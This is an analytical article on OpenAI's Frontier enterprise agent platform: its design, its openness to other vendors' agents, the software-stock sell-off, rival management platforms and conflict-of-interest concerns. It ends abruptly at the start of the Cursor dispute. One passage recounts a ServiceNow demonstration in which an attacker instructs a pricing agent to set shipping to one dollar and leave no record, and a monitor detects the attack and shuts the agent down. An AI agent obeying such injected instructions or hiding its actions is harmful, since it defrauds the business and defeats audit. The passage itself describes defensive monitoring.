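# OpenAI Frontier's openness to third-party agents and outside business systems

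## What Frontier is and what "open" can mean

OpenAI Frontier is an agent platform, software on which large companies build, deploy and manage many AI agents in one place. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced it on 5 February 2026. An agent, which OpenAI markets as an "AI coworker", is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks with tools. Microsoft, Salesforce and Google sell rival platforms. OpenAI promised that Frontier would also manage agents made by its customers and by other vendors, and that it would connect them to the data and applications a company already has.

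A retailer might have an agent that handles complaints about late parcels. The agent reads a complaint in the ticketing tool (the software that queues and tracks customers' requests), looks up the customer, checks the order, and issues a refund or passes the case to a person. A language model picks each step, but almost everything else depends on access to the retailer's other software.

The most important part of that software is the systems of record, the applications that hold a company's authoritative data on subjects such as its customers or staff. Many companies keep customer data in Salesforce, a customer relationship management (CRM) program, and personnel data in Workday. If two applications show different addresses for a customer, the company treats the one in the system of record as correct. Goldman (2026) describes these systems as "where the data actually lives" in *OpenAI announces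 Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises to power apps*.

Companies ended up with many unconnected agents because departments bought AI tools one at a time, each for one job, and the makers of business software put agents inside their own products, as Salesforce did with Agentforce and Microsoft with its Copilot agents. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that teams at her previous company, Instacart, spent months integrating separate tools that still did not work together. In *OpenAI Frontier*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Ashley, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) write that agents without shared context duplicate effort, make inconsistent decisions and add operational risk. At the retailer, for example, the complaints agent might send a refund to a customer whom a billing agent is chasing for an unpaid invoice.

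### The launch

OpenAI (2026) named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber as among the first companies to adopt Frontier. It added that dozens of existing customers, including Cisco, T-Mobile and the bank BBVA, had "already piloted Frontier's approach". Some coverage treated these pilots as adoption. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*, for instance, reported that dozens of companies had already adopted Frontier. Six named adopters is the safer count, because piloting an approach is a looser commitment than running a product.

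The results in the announcement should also be read with care, as targets for Frontier rather than evidence that it works. OpenAI described a manufacturer that cut production-optimization work from six weeks to one day, and an energy producer that raised output by up to 5%, worth more than a billion dollars in revenue. It named neither company and said both examples came from its work with businesses over the past few years. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*, OpenAI aimed to match such outcomes with its six initial customers.

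The six customers got mostly existing tools and help from OpenAI staff. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechTarget that Frontier would bundle ChatGPT's business subscriptions with the Agents SDK and AgentKit, two sets of tools for building agents. Forward-deployed engineers, OpenAI employees who work inside a customer's organization, would help connect these to the customer's systems. The spokesperson expected the engineers to work "on a more bespoke level" and said that Frontier was not yet a generally available packaged product. Ashley and colleagues called it "consultingware" and asked how OpenAI would make it scale.

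OpenAI also announced six Frontier Partners, young AI software companies that agreed to build on the platform and help support it: Abridge, Ambience, Clay, Decagon, Harvey and Sierra.

### The layers

OpenAI published a diagram that presents Frontier as a stack of layers. In February, the diagram was closer to a statement of design than a specification, because OpenAI had released very little documentation of the parts.

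The top of the diagram shows three interfaces where employees can use agents: ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's web browser Atlas, and the business applications a company already uses. A manager at the retailer could question the complaints agent in ChatGPT, or find its work inside the ticketing tool. OpenAI wrote that agents should not be "trapped behind a single UI" (user interface). By April the emphasis had shifted somewhat. *The next phase of enterprise AI*, by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser (2026), said employees would get things done primarily in a single OpenAI "superapp" that combines ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and web browsing.

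The layer below the interfaces holds three groups of agents: the customer's own, OpenAI's, and third-party agents from other software companies. To build an agent, a worker types a description of the task into a chat box and then connects the agent to the applications it will use, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Frontier agent management platform and new GPT-5.3-Codex model* (2026). Administrators can also import agents built on any model or programming framework, according to *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how importing works.

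The evaluation and optimization layer measures agents' work and feeds back the results, so managers can see what is going well and agents can improve. In its article, DeepLearning.AI infers from OpenAI's promotional images that customers can set two kinds of measure. One compares an agent's output with a known right answer, for example to check whether a refund matched company policy. The other uses a second language model to grade qualities such as politeness.

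Agent execution is the layer in which agents run. It needs a harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and steps so that it can work as an agent. It also needs a runtime, the computing environment in which the agent runs code, uses tools and stores files. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), which announced a managed service for developers in September, explains that both matter because useful agents have to coordinate subagents, save intermediate results and keep running reliably for days. OpenAI said at launch that Frontier's agents can run in local environments, in a company's own cloud infrastructure or in runtimes that OpenAI hosts. For urgent work, Frontier prioritizes fast access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI made no comparable promise about other companies' models.

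Business context is the layer of connected company data and knowledge that all the agents share. It draws on data warehouses (large stores of data for analysis), CRM programs, ticketing tools and internal applications. OpenAI also calls it a semantic layer, because it is meant to help agents understand the data as well as find it. Ashley and colleagues give the example of gross margin, which may appear in both a company's CRM and its finance software. An agent that fails to recognize the two figures as the same measure will either invent something or stall. They expect this layer to decide which vendors succeed.

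It is not clear where an agent's memory belongs in this stack. In the launch post, OpenAI discussed memories under execution, but its undated Frontier product page puts "durable institutional memory" under business context. This may just be loose copywriting. Still, memory is a large part of an agent's state, meaning everything it keeps between steps or sessions, including files, progress and permissions. A customer who wanted to move that state elsewhere would need to know which part of Frontier holds it.

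Security and governance apply across all the layers. Each agent has its own identity, much like an employee's account, with explicit permissions, and Frontier logs its actions so that people can audit them. The complaints agent might be allowed to read orders and issue small refunds but not to open personnel files. In February, Ashley and colleagues found nothing in OpenAI's documentation about security functions specific to agents, only general references to identity, compliance and monitoring. OpenAI's main security page did not yet list Frontier. The product page now describes agent identities, monitoring and detailed logs in a few sentences, and lists security standards with which the platform is "aligned".

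### Availability and price

OpenAI made Frontier available in February to "a limited set of customers" and promised broader availability "over the next few months". It did not disclose a price. Ashley and colleagues noted that OpenAI might charge by consumption, per agent or through a platform fee, and that the choice would affect how companies adopted Frontier.

Nine months later, OpenAI had apparently published neither a price nor an announcement of general availability. In an April note, Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as customers and mentioned "the right pricing and packaging", but gave no figure or date. In November 2026, the product page still had no price or statement of general availability. It described an Enterprise Frontier Program, which pairs customers with engineers from a unit called The OpenAI Deployment Company. Most likely, companies still get Frontier by negotiating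 with OpenAI, with engineers as part of the deal, but OpenAI has not said so explicitly.

The most detailed public account of a customer's progress with Frontier concerns HP. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that HP, which had begun testing Frontier in February, would expand its use after successful pilots. One engineer worked through 122 pull requests (proposed changes to code) across 43 projects in a matter of weeks, and a security team fixed in a day several bugs that it had expected to take up to a month. However, OpenAI credits these results to its models and describes the uses of Frontier itself mostly as still to come. Frontier "will help" with support for HP's customers and sales partners, and HP "is exploring" its use for diagnosing faults in fleets of computers. HP does already use Frontier to oversee agents. It can see which ones are running, what context each can use, how the company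 governs their actions and how it evaluates the results. Those agents are "built across OpenAI tools", so HP's experience is weak evidence of how well Frontier works with agents built on other companies' tools.

OpenAI's Frontier platform is easy to confuse with "frontier models", the industry's ordinary term for the most capable AI models. In June, OpenAI announced that its "frontier models" and Codex were generally available on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but this did not make the Frontier platform generally available. OpenAI's later launches of other agent products don't settle whether Frontier is generally available either. Those products include the Agents API and a product for customer support and outbound sales, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents* (2026) reported in July.

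### Four meanings of "open"

OpenAI's launch post uses the phrases "open standards" and "open agent execution environment", and has a section headed "Opening the AI ecosystem". None of this means that Frontier is open source, and OpenAI has not said that outsiders may read, change or run Frontier's own code. An open standard is a published specification that any vendor may implement, and a product can follow one while its code stays secret. TechTarget reported that at launch OpenAI had given details of only one open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to find and call outside tools and data sources.

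A company deciding whether to buy Frontier could reasonably mean four different things by "open". These are largely independent, so a platform might do well on one and badly on another. The opposite of all four is a closed agent stack, in which one vendor supplies the model, the agents, their management and often the data, and these parts work mainly with each other.

If Frontier is **open to others' agents**, it would accept an agent that the retailer bought from another software company, perhaps one that runs on a competitor's model. This openness comes in degrees. Showing an outside agent in a list is fairly easy. Limiting what it may do, grading its work, giving it the shared business context and stopping it when it goes wrong all require more cooperation from the agent's underlying software.

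**Open to outside data and applications.** This kind of openness depends on which of a customer's existing systems Frontier's agents can reach, and whether they can change records there or only read them. OpenAI does not control this alone, because Salesforce and Microsoft own some of those systems, and both sell their own agents.

"Open" can mean that customers are free to run a product on several clouds. Large companies rent computing from providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and often use more than one. OpenAI promises that agents can run in local, customer-run and OpenAI-hosted environments. That promise doesn't cover where the software that manages the agents runs, or where a customer can get the models the agents depend on.

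"Open" can mean that a platform is **easy to leave**. The opposite is lock-in, where a customer depends on a vendor because leaving would take time or money, or reduce performance. OpenAI promised "no abandoning agents or applications you've already deployed", but that covers joining Frontier, not leaving it. A company could bring all its agents to Frontier, spend two years building up memories, evaluations and permissions there, and then find that it could take little of this away. People raised this concern as soon as OpenAI announced Frontier. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a Platform to Build, Deploy, and Manage AI Agents* quoted a commenter on the forum Hacker News who asked why a company would tie its automation platform to its language model vendor when models change so fast. Tatyana Mamut, chief executive of Wayfound, told VentureBeat that companies did not want to commit to a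 single vendor while their AI strategies kept changing. Wayfound sells software for monitoring agents, so Mamut has a commercial interest in that view.

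## OpenAI's case for one platform for every company's agents

In its launch post for Frontier, OpenAI argued that AI models can do more than companies get out of them, and that the problem is how companies build and run agents, not the models' intelligence.

OpenAI wrote that many agent applications fail because they lack context, and that each new agent can add complexity instead of helping. Suppose the retailer's complaints agent can read orders but not the courier's delay notices. It might refuse a refund that the retailer owes. A more intelligent model would make the same mistake, because it could not read the notices either.

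Connecting agents to a company's systems is slow work. Data sits in many places, permissions are complicated, and OpenAI complained that every integration becomes a one-off project. If ten agents each need to use twelve systems, engineers may have to build and maintain 120 connections. If the agents and systems all connect to one shared layer instead, they need 22. Most agents need only a few systems, so the real saving would be smaller, but an eleventh agent would still need one new connection rather than several.

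A company could avoid some of this by buying all its agents from one maker, but OpenAI doesn't think any one maker will supply them all. "We're not going to build every single AI agent that companies need," Simo told reporters, according to Lin in *OpenAI Unveils Frontier, a Product for Building 'AI Co-Workers'*. The retailer might buy its complaints agent from one firm and a contract-review agent from another, and have its own staff build a third to set prices.

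OpenAI concludes that one platform should give all these agents the same context, the same identity rules and the same kind of evaluation. It says it took the idea from how companies manage people. Employers train new staff, pass on institutional knowledge, give feedback and limit what each person may do. On a common platform, the retailer could set one refund limit for every agent that can pay out money, whoever made the agent.

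OpenAI's main example is Simo's trouble with unconnected AI tools at Instacart, the grocery delivery company. According to Goldman, finding the tools meant assessing hundreds of software vendors, and Simo called the result "silos upon silos". She said she had dreamed of a single platform for creating and managing all of an organization's agents. Her account of the problem is believable, but it is weaker evidence that a single platform solves it, because Simo was selling one and Frontier customers still need integration work, much of it done by engineers OpenAI sends them.

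Dresser made a similar pitch at the launch briefing, where she said most companies still had no simple way to put agents to work "without the need to rework everything", Axios reported. In her April note, she wrote that competitors embed agents in a single product or environment, while Frontier's agents can move across a company's systems and data. An agent confined to the retailer's CRM program, for example, might have access to a customer's full record but no information about the missing parcel.

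The premise about integration has weakened since February, partly because of OpenAI's own work. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. Franzen (2026) explained in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that developers would no longer need to build a dedicated connection for every application. If that works reliably in large companies, connections will account for less of the cost of a new agent. Someone still has to decide what the agent may see and do, and make sure that all the agents use the same definition of "gross margin". OpenAI's case now depends more on shared context and control than on saving engineers' time.

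### The offer to software companies

OpenAI wants other software companies to put their agents on Frontier, and it offers them a sales channel in return. A young company that sells to a large one usually has to pass a security review and complete a long integration before anyone uses its product. If the customer already runs Frontier, much of the data and many of the access rules the product needs should already be in place. OpenAI promised that outside applications could work in a customer's real workflows "from day one". Simo described Frontier as a way to get vendors' products into large companies without further fragmenting those companies' systems.

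OpenAI expects to benefit too. Simo said companies might adopt OpenAI's tools faster because Frontier works with existing systems and other firms' agents (Seetharaman, 2026, *OpenAI unveils AI agent service as part of push to attract businesses*). Lin was blunter about the commercial aim, saying that if Frontier becomes a sort of standard for managing agents, whoever makes them, it will draw more business customers to OpenAI's other products.

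The offer is less attractive to large, established vendors. Lin reported that customers could adopt agents from Microsoft, Oracle and SAP through Frontier, and could also use those companies as sources of data for agents they build themselves. A start-up with one good agent and no large customers has little to lose from this, but SAP would gain a place to sell its agents while helping customers' own agents compete with them.

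OpenAI, which owns the channel, may also become a competitor to the vendors that use it. Simo called Frontier "a recognition that we're not going to build everything ourselves", but that leaves OpenAI free to build whatever looks most profitable. In July it launched Presence, its own agent product for businesses (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI's latest service wants to get your company build and get better*). By then OpenAI's products extended to customer support, where some of its Frontier Partners sell agents. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's SaaSageddon fears need perspective* argues that OpenAI has to disrupt business software to justify at least part of its valuation. None of this breaks Simo's promise, but vendors would be unwise to assume that OpenAI will stay out of their markets.

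### Per-seat licences and the fall in software shares

The software industry's main objection concerns how it earns money. Salesforce, Workday and similar companies rent out software over the internet, which is known as software as a service (SaaS), and many charge per seat, a fee for each employee with an account. If the retailer pays for 100 seats in its CRM program and agents take over the work of 40 of those employees, it could cut its bill by 40% even though the program still stores the same customer records and handles as many complaints. Goldman notes that if an agent can carry out sales work without anyone logging into Salesforce, per-seat fees could lose their justification.

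Besides fees, vendors could lose direct contact with the people who use their software. Employees who spend all day in Salesforce know it well and resist switching, and Salesforce can easily show them its newest features. If they give their instructions to an agent in ChatGPT instead, Salesforce becomes a database that they rarely see. Goldman describes investors' fear that AI companies will come between software vendors and their customers, who would then have less reason to buy the vendors' own agents.

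Investors were already selling software shares when Frontier appeared. IGV, an exchange-traded fund that holds software shares, lost more than 14% in the six trading sessions to Tuesday 3 February, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). It lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, though the two periods overlap. The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4% on the Tuesday and another 0.73% on the Wednesday, its sixth loss in a row. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) puts the loss at about $830 billion, less than its headline suggests. For the Tuesday alone, Lin gives a loss of over $300 billion across software and data companies, while DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* gives more than $285 billion.

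Frontier did not cause these losses, because OpenAI only announced it on the Thursday. The usual explanation is that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on Friday 30 January. The plug-ins automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. LexisNexis' *Anthropic’s new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* attributes this explanation only to "some investors", but the explanation fits Tuesday's losses, which were especially heavy among companies that sell legal information. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18% at one point.

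The plug-ins can't be the whole explanation. The index had six straight losses up to Wednesday 4 February, so it started falling on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released them. The Wealth Advisor's *‘Get Me Out’* reports that worries about the industry had been building for months and had grown when Anthropic first released Cowork in January. Lin also names a new version of OpenAI's Codex, released on the Monday, as one of the triggers. The plug-ins most likely turned an existing decline into a rout. Axios reported that many investors left the sector entirely because they could not tell which companies would survive.

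They also feared different things. An analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler worried about "seat-compression", the loss of licences described above. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, traces the sell-off to the fear that companies would use AI to write their own applications cheaply instead of renting software. Frontier has little to do with that second fear, because an agent that works across Salesforce and Workday still needs both.

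In her reply, Simo called Frontier "excellent news for the software sector", because vendors could use it to distribute their agents and OpenAI did not intend it to replace existing software. She was in effect saying that vendors who adapt will gain. Another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, suggested that people optimistic about AI might sensibly bet on older software companies too, according to *OpenAI's COO says if you're bullish on AI, you can be bullish*.

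The reply addresses vendors' fear of being replaced better than their fear of selling fewer seats. A vendor could sell a popular agent through Frontier and still lose more in licence fees than the agent earns. Simo also predicted that by the end of 2026, fleets of agents directed by people would do most digital work in leading companies. If she is right, far fewer employees will need accounts in the underlying software. Vendors could charge instead for the work their software does or for agents' access to it, but they would have to change a business model that has served them very well.

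The vendors have fared better since February than many investors expected. The software index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April, but on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025. Several analysts told Jose that the evidence had not justified so much fear. But on 17 November Salesforce shares fell 9.45% without the company publishing any results. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) reports two explanations: prominent technology outages had unsettled investors, and fund managers were selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's stock market listing.

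Sales are a better guide than share prices to whether customers are leaving. Salesforce's revenue for the quarter to 31 October rose 13% to $11.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought, contributed $470 million of that, and without it revenue would have grown about 8%. The shares still fell, which *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes to a soft forecast for the next quarter. These figures rule out a sudden collapse, but they don't show how many seats customers are paying for, so a slow loss of licences remains possible.

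### Who should own the common layer

Even if all of OpenAI's premises are true, they imply only that a company's agents need some things in common, not that one product must supply them all. The retailer could keep its definitions of business terms in its data warehouse, give agents identities in the directory that already manages employees' accounts, and measure their work with a separate monitoring tool. An open standard could also save much of the work of connecting agents to systems. If each system offers one standard interface and each agent can use it, the retailer again needs 22 pieces of work rather than 120. But such a standard would not settle what "gross margin" means, so the case for one shared place is stronger for business context than for everything else.

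The claim that a company that makes models should own the layer is a further step, and OpenAI's comparison of agents with employees supports the opposite conclusion. A firm that hires temporary staff from several agencies does not normally ask one of those agencies to keep the personnel files and appraise the others' workers. If no vendor will build every agent, as Simo says, customers also have more reason to want the layer run by a company that sells no agents.

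OpenAI also has some reasons for thinking that a model maker should provide the platform. Its engineers pass what they learn at customers' sites to its researchers, who can improve the models for that kind of work. Frontier also gives urgent tasks fast access to those models. Dresser argues that OpenAI is unusually well placed because it builds the "full stack", from infrastructure and models to the interfaces that employees use. When an agent fails halfway through a refund, a company that controls both the model and the runtime can look for the fault in both. Dresser adds that employees already know ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users in April. Their familiarity with it is a good reason to offer ChatGPT as an interface, but OpenAI itself says that agents should be reachable through any interface.

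Apart from familiarity with ChatGPT, these advantages go mostly to agents that run on OpenAI's models. If the retailer's contract-review agent runs on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's researchers can't improve the model behind it, and fast access to OpenAI's models doesn't help it. So the stronger the case for OpenAI owning the platform, the less equally other companies' agents are likely to be treated. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* gives a simpler reason for OpenAI's interest in the platform: it has to sell large companies more than language models. That is a sound motive for OpenAI, but it doesn't give customers a reason to choose it. OpenAI's argument should persuade a company that already runs most of its agents on OpenAI's models much more than one that buys from several model makers and wants to keep doing so.

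## The case for managing agents elsewhere

A company that doesn't want OpenAI to manage its agents has two main alternatives. It can manage them through the business software that already holds its data and accounts, as Salesforce and Microsoft recommend. Or it can choose a manager with less to gain from the success of any particular agent or model, as others recommend.

### Agents inside the system of record

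Suppose the retailer's CRM program lets support staff see only customers in their own country and requires a manager to approve any refund above $200. Administrators have added hundreds of such rules. An agent that works inside the program has to follow them from its first day. If a separate platform decides what the agent may do, someone has to copy the rules into it. When the retailer lowers the limit to $150, someone has to change it in both places. Until they do, the agent may pay refunds without the approval they now require.

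Ashley and colleagues also point out that OpenAI lacks business software makers' domain expertise and years of experience with large companies. They think a general-purpose platform can handle simple tasks, but that harder ones depend on details of a company's processes and sometimes on regulation. For example, it is harder to refund half of a discounted order that crossed a border, with duty already paid, than to refund a lost parcel.

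Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, and other vendors of data platforms have asserted that AI tools are nothing without the data stored in those platforms, according to *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026). Another Salesforce executive, Madhav Thattai, calls Agentforce an "operating system for humans and agents", TechInformed reported in February. Thattai emphasizes its shared business context and its deterministic controls, which are fixed rules that give the same result every time, regardless of the language model's output.

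Microsoft's version of the argument depends more on accounts than on customer data. Microsoft (2025) introduced its agent platform, Agent 365, as the "next evolution of the existing systems that already run your enterprise". One of those systems is Entra, Microsoft's directory of employees' accounts. When an employee leaves, an administrator can cut off their access to every connected application by disabling one account. Agent 365 puts agents in the same directory, so the administrator can do the same to an agent that misbehaves. This is arguably a stronger argument than Salesforce's, because a company's directory covers all its departments, which its CRM program usually doesn't.

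Managing agents in the system of record is a problem for a large company because it has several such systems. Handling a late parcel, for example, involves the ticketing tool, the CRM, the order system and the courier's data. Salesforce can argue that it knows the customer best, and Workday can argue the same about staff. Josh Bersin's *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything* (2026) notes that Workday has introduced an agent manager called the Agent System of Record. A retailer that accepted every vendor's argument would end up with four or five agent managers, which is close to the problem Simo complained about at Instacart.

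Salesforce has also weakened its own argument. In August Salesforce (2026) announced AIforce, which makes a customer's data and workflows available to "any agent" through MCP, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which programs call one another) and command-line tools. The first product to use it, made with Anthropic, is a plug-in with 37 prebuilt sales skills that lets salespeople update Salesforce records without leaving Claude. Salesforce says its business logic and governance are available through AIforce too. If so, an agent on Frontier would have to respect the $200 limit just as an Agentforce agent does. The system-of-record argument is a good reason to enforce rules where the data is, but it doesn't follow that the same vendor should manage the agents.

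### Neutral managers

The case for a neutral manager is that a company that sells agents or models has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when customers choose its own. A vendor with no leading agents would have less reason to favor some agents over others. So would a cloud provider that sells many companies' models, because it can charge for computing whichever model the customer picks.

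When OpenAI launched Frontier, Constellation Research wrote that the large clouds "simply look more neutral", and put ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments and other internal services, in the same group. This was an analyst's passing remark, not the result of a comparison, and all of these companies have commercial interests of their own. Google makes the Gemini models. Microsoft sells Copilot agents and owns a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. ServiceNow sells its own agents, although it doesn't compete with OpenAI to make the most capable models.

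Cloud providers do have a weaker interest in which model customers choose. Amazon makes money whether the retailer's complaints agent runs on Claude or an OpenAI model, as long as it runs on Amazon's computers, so it has a much stronger interest in keeping the agent there.

OpenAI's interests are roughly the reverse. Ashley and colleagues write that OpenAI presents Frontier as a neutral layer that isn't tied to any one cloud or set of applications, which they think will attract companies that use several clouds. Constellation Research also thought Frontier might appeal to companies that want to avoid lock-in to a SaaS vendor. Each of these companies is neutral about some things and not others, so a buyer has to decide which bias would hurt it most. A retailer that keeps everything on Amazon's cloud would lose little from Amazon's bias, but OpenAI's could hurt it whenever another company released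 a better model. A retailer that uses three clouds and only OpenAI's models might reasonably choose Frontier.

### The rival platforms

Salesforce customers build and run agents in Agentforce, and use Agent Fabric, from Salesforce's integration business MuleSoft, to coordinate them with third-party agents that don't work through Agentforce. MuleSoft's *Agent Fabric* page says that the product's scanners automatically find and register agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms, and that customers can connect any language model. Agent Fabric supports MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents. Salesforce's *Agent Fabric* page promises "total control" of all these agents, but finding and registering them would not by itself give a customer that control.

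Microsoft has published more detail about Agent 365 than OpenAI has about Frontier, including a price. Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May for $15 per user per month, or as part of a larger subscription (Microsoft, 2026). It covers Microsoft's own agents and agents from partners such as Zendesk, which customers can manage without integration work.

Agents on other companies' platforms are harder to manage. In June, Microsoft documentation listed four platforms from which administrators could import agents: Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. The administrator enters credentials for the platform, and Agent 365 copies its agents into a registry. The other platform's API determines what the administrator can do next. For Google, the permissions Microsoft requests let Agent 365 list agents, read their details and delete them. The feature was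 still in preview, and Microsoft said it was not meant for production use.

In November Microsoft (2026) went further and began giving Entra identities to agents from eleven outside platforms, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, a rollout it expected to finish in December. On some platforms, administrators can also see what someone asked an agent to do, which tools it used and whether it succeeded. This too is a preview, and the capabilities vary by platform. Microsoft says that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, but it doesn't say how many came from other companies or how many of those an administrator could stop.

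Because Microsoft makes Windows, it can find some agents that employees have installed on their own computers and block them without help from the agents' makers. OpenAI can't easily match this advantage. Microsoft started with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's machine.

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower monitored only AI on the company's own platform when it launched in 2025. In May 2026, ServiceNow announced 30 integrations that find AI systems on the three big clouds and in applications from SAP, Oracle and Workday, along with a "kill switch" to shut agents down. Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond Control Tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an attacker told a pricing agent to set the shipping price to one dollar and leave no record. Control Tower detected the attack and shut down the agent with an administrator's approval.

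Techzine was impressed but doubted that ServiceNow could do this everywhere. ServiceNow can monitor much of what agents do on the large clouds, because their agent platforms report it in a common format, OpenTelemetry. Monitoring an agent that a customer runs in its own software container takes extra work. To stop an agent on someone else's platform, ServiceNow needs an API that the platform's owner may not provide. It could instead revoke the agent's permissions, so that the agent fails at its next step, but Techzine expects this to be much harder in business applications. Their makers want to sell their own licences and agents, and have little reason to help an outsider switch those agents off. Frontier will probably meet the same resistance.

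Google and Amazon mainly offer platforms for building and running agents. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, until recently called Vertex AI, and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore let customers' developers choose among models from several makers. Anthropic offers Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works in a folder the user selects, and Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts developers' agents.

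The table sets Frontier beside these products. Most entries are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and outsiders have tested few of them.

| Platform | Whose agents | Whose models | Connections to outside systems | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Frontier | The customer's, OpenAI's and, OpenAI promises, other vendors' | Any, OpenAI promises, with fast access to its own | Data warehouses, CRM programs, ticketing tools and internal applications; MCP | Agents run locally, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's servers |
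| Salesforce Agentforce and Agent Fabric | Agentforce agents; third-party agents through Agent Fabric | Claude by default in Agentforce; any through Agent Fabric | MCP, A2A, APIs and MuleSoft connectors | Agentforce on Salesforce's platform; outside agents stay where they are |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Microsoft's, partners' and those on eleven outside platforms, partly in preview | Whichever the agent already uses | A separate connection to each outside platform | Management in Microsoft's cloud; outside agents stay where they are |
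| ServiceNow AI Control Tower | ServiceNow's and those it finds on other clouds and applications | Any | 30 integrations; MCP | Management on ServiceNow's platform; outside agents stay where they are |
| Google Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Those that customers build on it | Google's and other makers', including Anthropic's | MCP and A2A | Google's cloud |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Those that customers build on it | Several makers', including Anthropic's and OpenAI's | MCP and APIs | Amazon's cloud |
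| Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Managed Agents | Those that run on Claude | Anthropic's | MCP and plug-ins | Cowork on the user's computer; Managed Agents on Anthropic's servers |

None of these rivals is a completely closed agent stack. Agentforce without Agent Fabric comes closest, because Salesforce then supplies the agents, their management and the customer data. Salesforce has also narrowed the choice of model somewhat. According to Tunguz's *The Price of Entry to the Frontier* (2026), it made Claude the default in Agentforce and in Slack, its messaging program, and buyers may have to negotiate for the right to change it. Agent Fabric and AIforce make Salesforce much more open to outside agents, but LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) argues that the ready-made interfaces Salesforce sells on top of its newly opened software introduce a form of proprietary lock-in.

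Anthropic's products run only Claude, but they work with data that other companies hold. Google and Amazon offer a wide choice of models but expect customers to run the agents on their clouds. Agent 365 and AI Control Tower are the most open to other companies' agents and compete most directly with Frontier. But they tie customers to their own management tools. For example, a company that gives all its agents Entra identities will find it hard to stop using Entra.

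Dresser's claim in April that competitors embed agents in a single product or environment was doubtful when she made it and is now out of date. Microsoft had said five months earlier that Agent 365 would manage agents from third-party platforms. Josh Bersin says that by May, ServiceNow, Microsoft and Workday were all promising to manage any agent, whoever built it.

### OpenAI as the judge of its competitors' agents

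In February, *Management for Agents* judged that Microsoft's Agent 365 focused more on security and governance, while Frontier had more features for building, evaluating and improving agents. A conflict of interest could do the most damage in evaluation.

The retailer might test two complaints agents, one on an OpenAI model and one on Claude, and keep whichever scores better in Frontier. OpenAI would earn more if its own model won. The retailer can check for itself whether each refund followed company policy, but a score for politeness is harder to check. Frontier seems to let another language model grade such qualities, and if OpenAI made that model too, it might give higher scores to the kind of answer OpenAI trains its models to produce. OpenAI could also, without any dishonesty, write default tests for the tasks it knows best, which are likely to be the ones its models do well.

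Managing agents on Frontier could also give OpenAI information about competitors' products. Frontier logs what agents do, and detailed logs could show which tools a competitor's agent calls, in what order, and how it recovers from mistakes. A company that sells customer support agents might not want OpenAI to have those logs, because OpenAI now sells a customer support product too.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has skewed an evaluation or misused a competitor's logs, but also hardly any that it has treated competitors fairly. HP's agents are built with OpenAI's tools, so they don't test how OpenAI treats competitors.

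The same objection applies to Microsoft, which supervises OpenAI's and Salesforce's agents while selling Copilot. It has been less serious for Microsoft because giving an agent an identity and limiting its access leaves less room for favoritism than scoring its work. But in November Microsoft added a preview of analytics that show where a company's spending on AI is paying off and recommend what to do next. If those recommendations start to compare Copilot with other companies' agents, customers should be as wary of them as of OpenAI's scores.

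OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the neutrality objection directly. It has promised that Frontier will work with other companies' agents, but that promise reveals little about how Frontier will grade them. OpenAI's best defense is that it needs customers' trust. The Deep View's *OpenAI makes new enterprise play with Frontier* (2026) quotes Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that being only a chat assistant or a supplier of models "limits the company's enterprise future". If a large customer caught Frontier marking down agents that run on Claude, OpenAI could lose far more than it gained in extra sales. That should deter deliberate cheating, but it would do less to prevent default tests that happen to suit OpenAI's models, because nobody at OpenAI would need to intend the bias and customers might never notice it. If Frontier allows it, a careful customer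 could write its own tests and have a model from a third company do the grading.

### The Cursor dispute

In August, OpenAI's critics got apparent proof that the company would use its position against competitors. OpenAI told SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier and already owned xAI, an OpenAI competitor that makes the Grok models.

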